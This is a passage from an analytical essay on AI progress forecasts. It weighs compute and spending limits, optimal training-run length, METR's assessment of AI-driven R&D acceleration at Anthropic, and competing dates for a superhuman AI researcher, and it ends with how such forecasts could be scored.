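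Ord's next premise is that inference costs recur with every use. With a fixed stock of chips, an ability that takes 100 times as many tokens can be used on only a hundredth as many tasks. But falling prices limit how long this delays wide use, so the premise matters mainly for how long a new ability takes to spread and has little bearing on when it first appears.

The third premise, that compute growth will run into limits, is the strongest for the late 2020s. OpenAI and Anthropic can increase their compute faster than the world's supply of chips grows only by taking a larger share of that supply. In an illustration by Epoch AI, their share reaches about 80% within five years. After that, their compute can grow only as fast as the supply does.

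Epoch AI estimates that continued fourfold growth would then require spending on chips and data centres to more than double every year. That spending is approaching $1 trillion a year, or almost 1% of world output. If it is $1 trillion in 2027 and doubles annually, it will reach $8 trillion in 2030, nearly 8% of today's world output. Investors would spend that much only if AI were already greatly speeding up economic growth. But Epoch doesn't expect an abrupt stop, because even if annual spending stopped growing, companies would keep adding chips for years, and the chips would keep improving.

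### Training runs to about 2030

Developers have also scaled up by training for longer, but they can't extend runs much further. Epoch AI found that the length of frontier training runs has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and expects it to reach a practical limit of about nine months around 2027. The limit exists because a developer who starts later can use better chips and algorithms.

The arithmetic is short. Suppose the release date is fixed and a run lasts L years. It gets L years of chip time, but with the chips and methods of the day it started, which are worse by a factor of e^(−gL) if both together improve at rate g. The product L × e^(−gL) is largest when

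**L = 1 ÷ g**

With algorithms improving threefold a year and chips 1.35-fold, g is ln 3 + ln 1.35, or 1.40, and the best run length is 8.6 months, the same as Epoch's median. Faster research shortens the best run, and if algorithms improved ninefold a year, it would last under five months.

If run lengths stop growing and nothing else changes, training compute will grow about 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold. Developers could make up the difference by using more chips at once or linking several data centres.

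A simple extrapolation from Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, assuming fivefold growth a year, gives 1.6 × 10³⁰ FLOP by mid-2030. An estimate based on planned data centres, chip memory and the supply of text is much lower. On one plausible set of assumptions, the largest pre-training run grows from 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 2026 to 2 × 10²⁸ in 2028 and 2.2 × 10²⁹ in 2031. Growth is almost fourfold a year until 2028 and 2.2-fold a year afterwards, which is close to the halving in the worked example.

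Chip memory matters because a model has to fit on a few linked racks to generate text at a tolerable speed. The racks due in the next few years should hold models far larger than today's, so memory is unlikely to be the main limit by 2028. The supply of text is a more serious problem. The 2031 model would ideally train on about 15 times as much text as is likely to exist. Its developer could repeat the text about four times and make the model about four times larger than it would otherwise be, but this would waste some compute. Data from video or users' coding sessions could ease the shortage.

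### The case for faster progress

The optimistic case also has three premises. One is that larger pre-training runs are possible again. OpenAI's perplexity scores started falling quickly in 2026, and the chips for bigger runs are on the way. OpenAI forecast internally that its data centres would reach "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027, up from 1.9 at the end of 2025. If that means 12 gigawatts, power would grow about 2.5-fold a year, and computing capacity would grow faster. The evidence supports this premise well for the next year or two, but growth could slow after that.

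Another premise is that efficiency will keep improving. If algorithms kept becoming 3.5 times more efficient each year with no growth in compute, time horizons would still double about every 15 months. Whitfill's model implies that those improvements would gradually stop too. The two sides can therefore agree about the past rate of algorithmic progress and still disagree about how long it would continue after compute growth slowed.

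The most important premise is that AI now speeds up AI research. METR predicted in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* that AI research would be substantially automated once time horizons reached tens of hours. It could test that prediction in the autumn of 2026.

### What METR found at Anthropic

The main conclusion of *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) is that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from August to October, where they examined benchmark scores for unreleased models and records of training compute and staff numbers, and interviewed about 15 employees.

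The estimate rests largely on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, where scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data give between 1.1 and 2.9, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. METR also cautions that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

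METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. In the worked example, compute contributes 0.60 orders of magnitude a year, and algorithms, including better data and training tasks, contribute 0.54. For the total to double while compute contributes the same amount, the contribution from algorithms has to triple, to 1.69. Algorithms would then be improving 49-fold a year instead of 3.5-fold. If progress sped up only 1.4-fold, they would be improving tenfold a year, which is more believable. Part of the apparent doubling may therefore come from the slow baseline or the choice of tests, though the return to effective compute could also have risen.

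METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, though it calls this figure very uncertain. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence. Faster researchers also don't speed up the whole company by the same factor, since research needs compute too. Estimates of how much faster individual researchers must work to double overall progress vary widely. In July, METR guessed about 3.5 times. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* puts the figure at about 5. Anthropic had said that doubling would take roughly ten times the speed-up it was observing, or around 40 if its staff really were four times as productive. If METR's guess is right, Anthropic's figure was probably far too high.

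METR also looked for limits on algorithms, compute or data that would stop further progress within 12 months, and didn't find any. It isn't confident in this, because its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the work.

Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He wrote that publishing what drives the speed-up would give other developers a roadmap. He also wrote that he agreed with many of METR's conclusions.

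### Forecasts for 2027 and for 2040

Five days after METR's assessment, the AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, moved its forecasts much earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slows development by much. Once it exists, a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than have the world's best human team without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

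Their starting point is that AI has made progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. That is about what METR's figures give if AI accounts for 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale, since 2^0.8 is 1.74. They used several methods to get from there to a date:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in AI's research taste (its skill at choosing experiments) | July or September 2027 |
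| Extend the trend in how much faster staff say they work | mid-2028 |
| Extend the trend in how far Anthropic has automated research tasks | late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in speed-up per point of the capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the simulations that match a 1.7-fold speed-up now | February 2027 |

The methods agree fairly well, but they aren't independent because they rely heavily on one company's data. The last method is especially sensitive to error in METR's estimate. Before November, even the most aggressive version of the group's model gave less than a 4% chance of so large a speed-up by that date. Filtering discards all the other simulations, so if the real speed-up is smaller, it has kept the wrong ones. With METR's figure of 1.4 for all developers and the same 80% share, AI would be speeding up progress only 1.3-fold.

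AI Futures Project had already shortened its forecasts twice in 2026. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only a slight further change. Zvi thinks the November revision goes too far. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

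Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, expects a much longer wait. In a debate that Dwarkesh Patel published on 27 November, he gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation is 2040. Erdil has argued for years that research needs experiments as well as ideas, so a vast number of AI researchers sharing the same chips would soon be waiting for results. He also thinks automating the rest of the economy requires many abilities that today's models lack, and that developing them will take much more compute and data.

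Whitfill and colleagues' model with labour roughly shows why the two camps disagree. It gives labour about two thirds of the weight in research and experimental compute one third. If AI researchers count as labour and compute growth halves, time horizons would keep growing at the old pace if effective research labour grew about 6.7-fold a year, compared with 1.6-fold for OpenAI's staff. That seems achievable if AI can do most research work. But in this formula, more thinking can always make up for fewer experiments. If each idea instead needs a fixed amount of compute to test, extra researchers add almost nothing once all the chips are in use, and Erdil's dates look more reasonable.

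METR found that progress sped up without faster compute growth, which supports the AI Futures Project's position on this point. But the finding covers only one year, during which researchers may have been using their existing compute better.

### Serving users or running experiments

Chips that are answering users' questions can't run experiments at the same time. If OpenAI had kept R&D at its 2024 share of compute spending, about three quarters instead of half, it would have bought roughly 40% more R&D compute with its 2025 budget. With compute growing fourfold a year, that is worth about three months of growth.

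OpenAI couldn't have kept the whole compute budget without users, because the money for chips comes from customers and from investors impressed by the number of users. Anthropic's customers pay several times what it costs to serve them, and the surplus helps pay for research. Free ChatGPT users take up compute and bring in little revenue beyond advertising. The split between consumer and work use therefore matters for forecasts, because growth in paid work use funds future research much better than the same growth in free consumer use.

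Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Chip supply can't grow that fast, so in the short run a company facing a surge in demand must take compute away from research or turn customers away. Over several years, the revenue from that surge pays for more research, as long as chip manufacturers can expand production.

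AI agents that do research complicate this accounting. When an Anthropic employee has Claude run an experiment, the tokens count as inference, but they speed up research. If agents become good enough to do research alone, a company may earn more in the long run by giving them chips that now serve customers. Its models would then improve faster, while the useful work it sells would grow more slowly.

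### Forecasting ability and forecasting economic effect

A company could automate its own research in 2027 and keep the model private for months, with almost no effect on national statistics. Useful work could also grow quickly without any new model abilities, because if no better model appeared for two years, prices would probably keep falling and businesses would keep finding uses for the models they had.

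*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) extrapolated the revenue of frontier AI companies from about $20 billion a year, growing 4.1-fold a year, and reached $100 trillion around the end of 2031. That is close to the current output of the world economy, so growth will have to slow before then unless AI transforms the economy. The paper gives revenue some weight but notes that nobody knows what level of revenue would correspond to human-level AI.

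Forecasts of AI ability should name the tasks, the success rate, the maximum cost and the date. For example, someone could score the forecast "a 50% time horizon of one month by the end of 2028, at a lower cost than a human" if METR or another group builds tasks that long. Forecasts of a superhuman AI researcher are harder to score, because no company will dismiss its research staff just to test whether AI can replace them. Two workable substitutes are the share of real research tasks that agents finish unaided, which OpenAI already tracks, and the pace of progress for a known amount of compute.

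The best measure of economic effect would be useful work minus the time people spend checking and correcting it. Revenue and productivity figures are easier to get, but a forecaster who uses them should say in advance how the forecast will treat falling prices and free use.

Forecasts that assume no deliberate slowdown also need to say in advance how much restraint would count as one. Otherwise, if governments or companies restrain development in 2027 and no superhuman researcher appears, the AI Futures Project could fairly say that its assumption failed, and readers could not hold it to the forecast.
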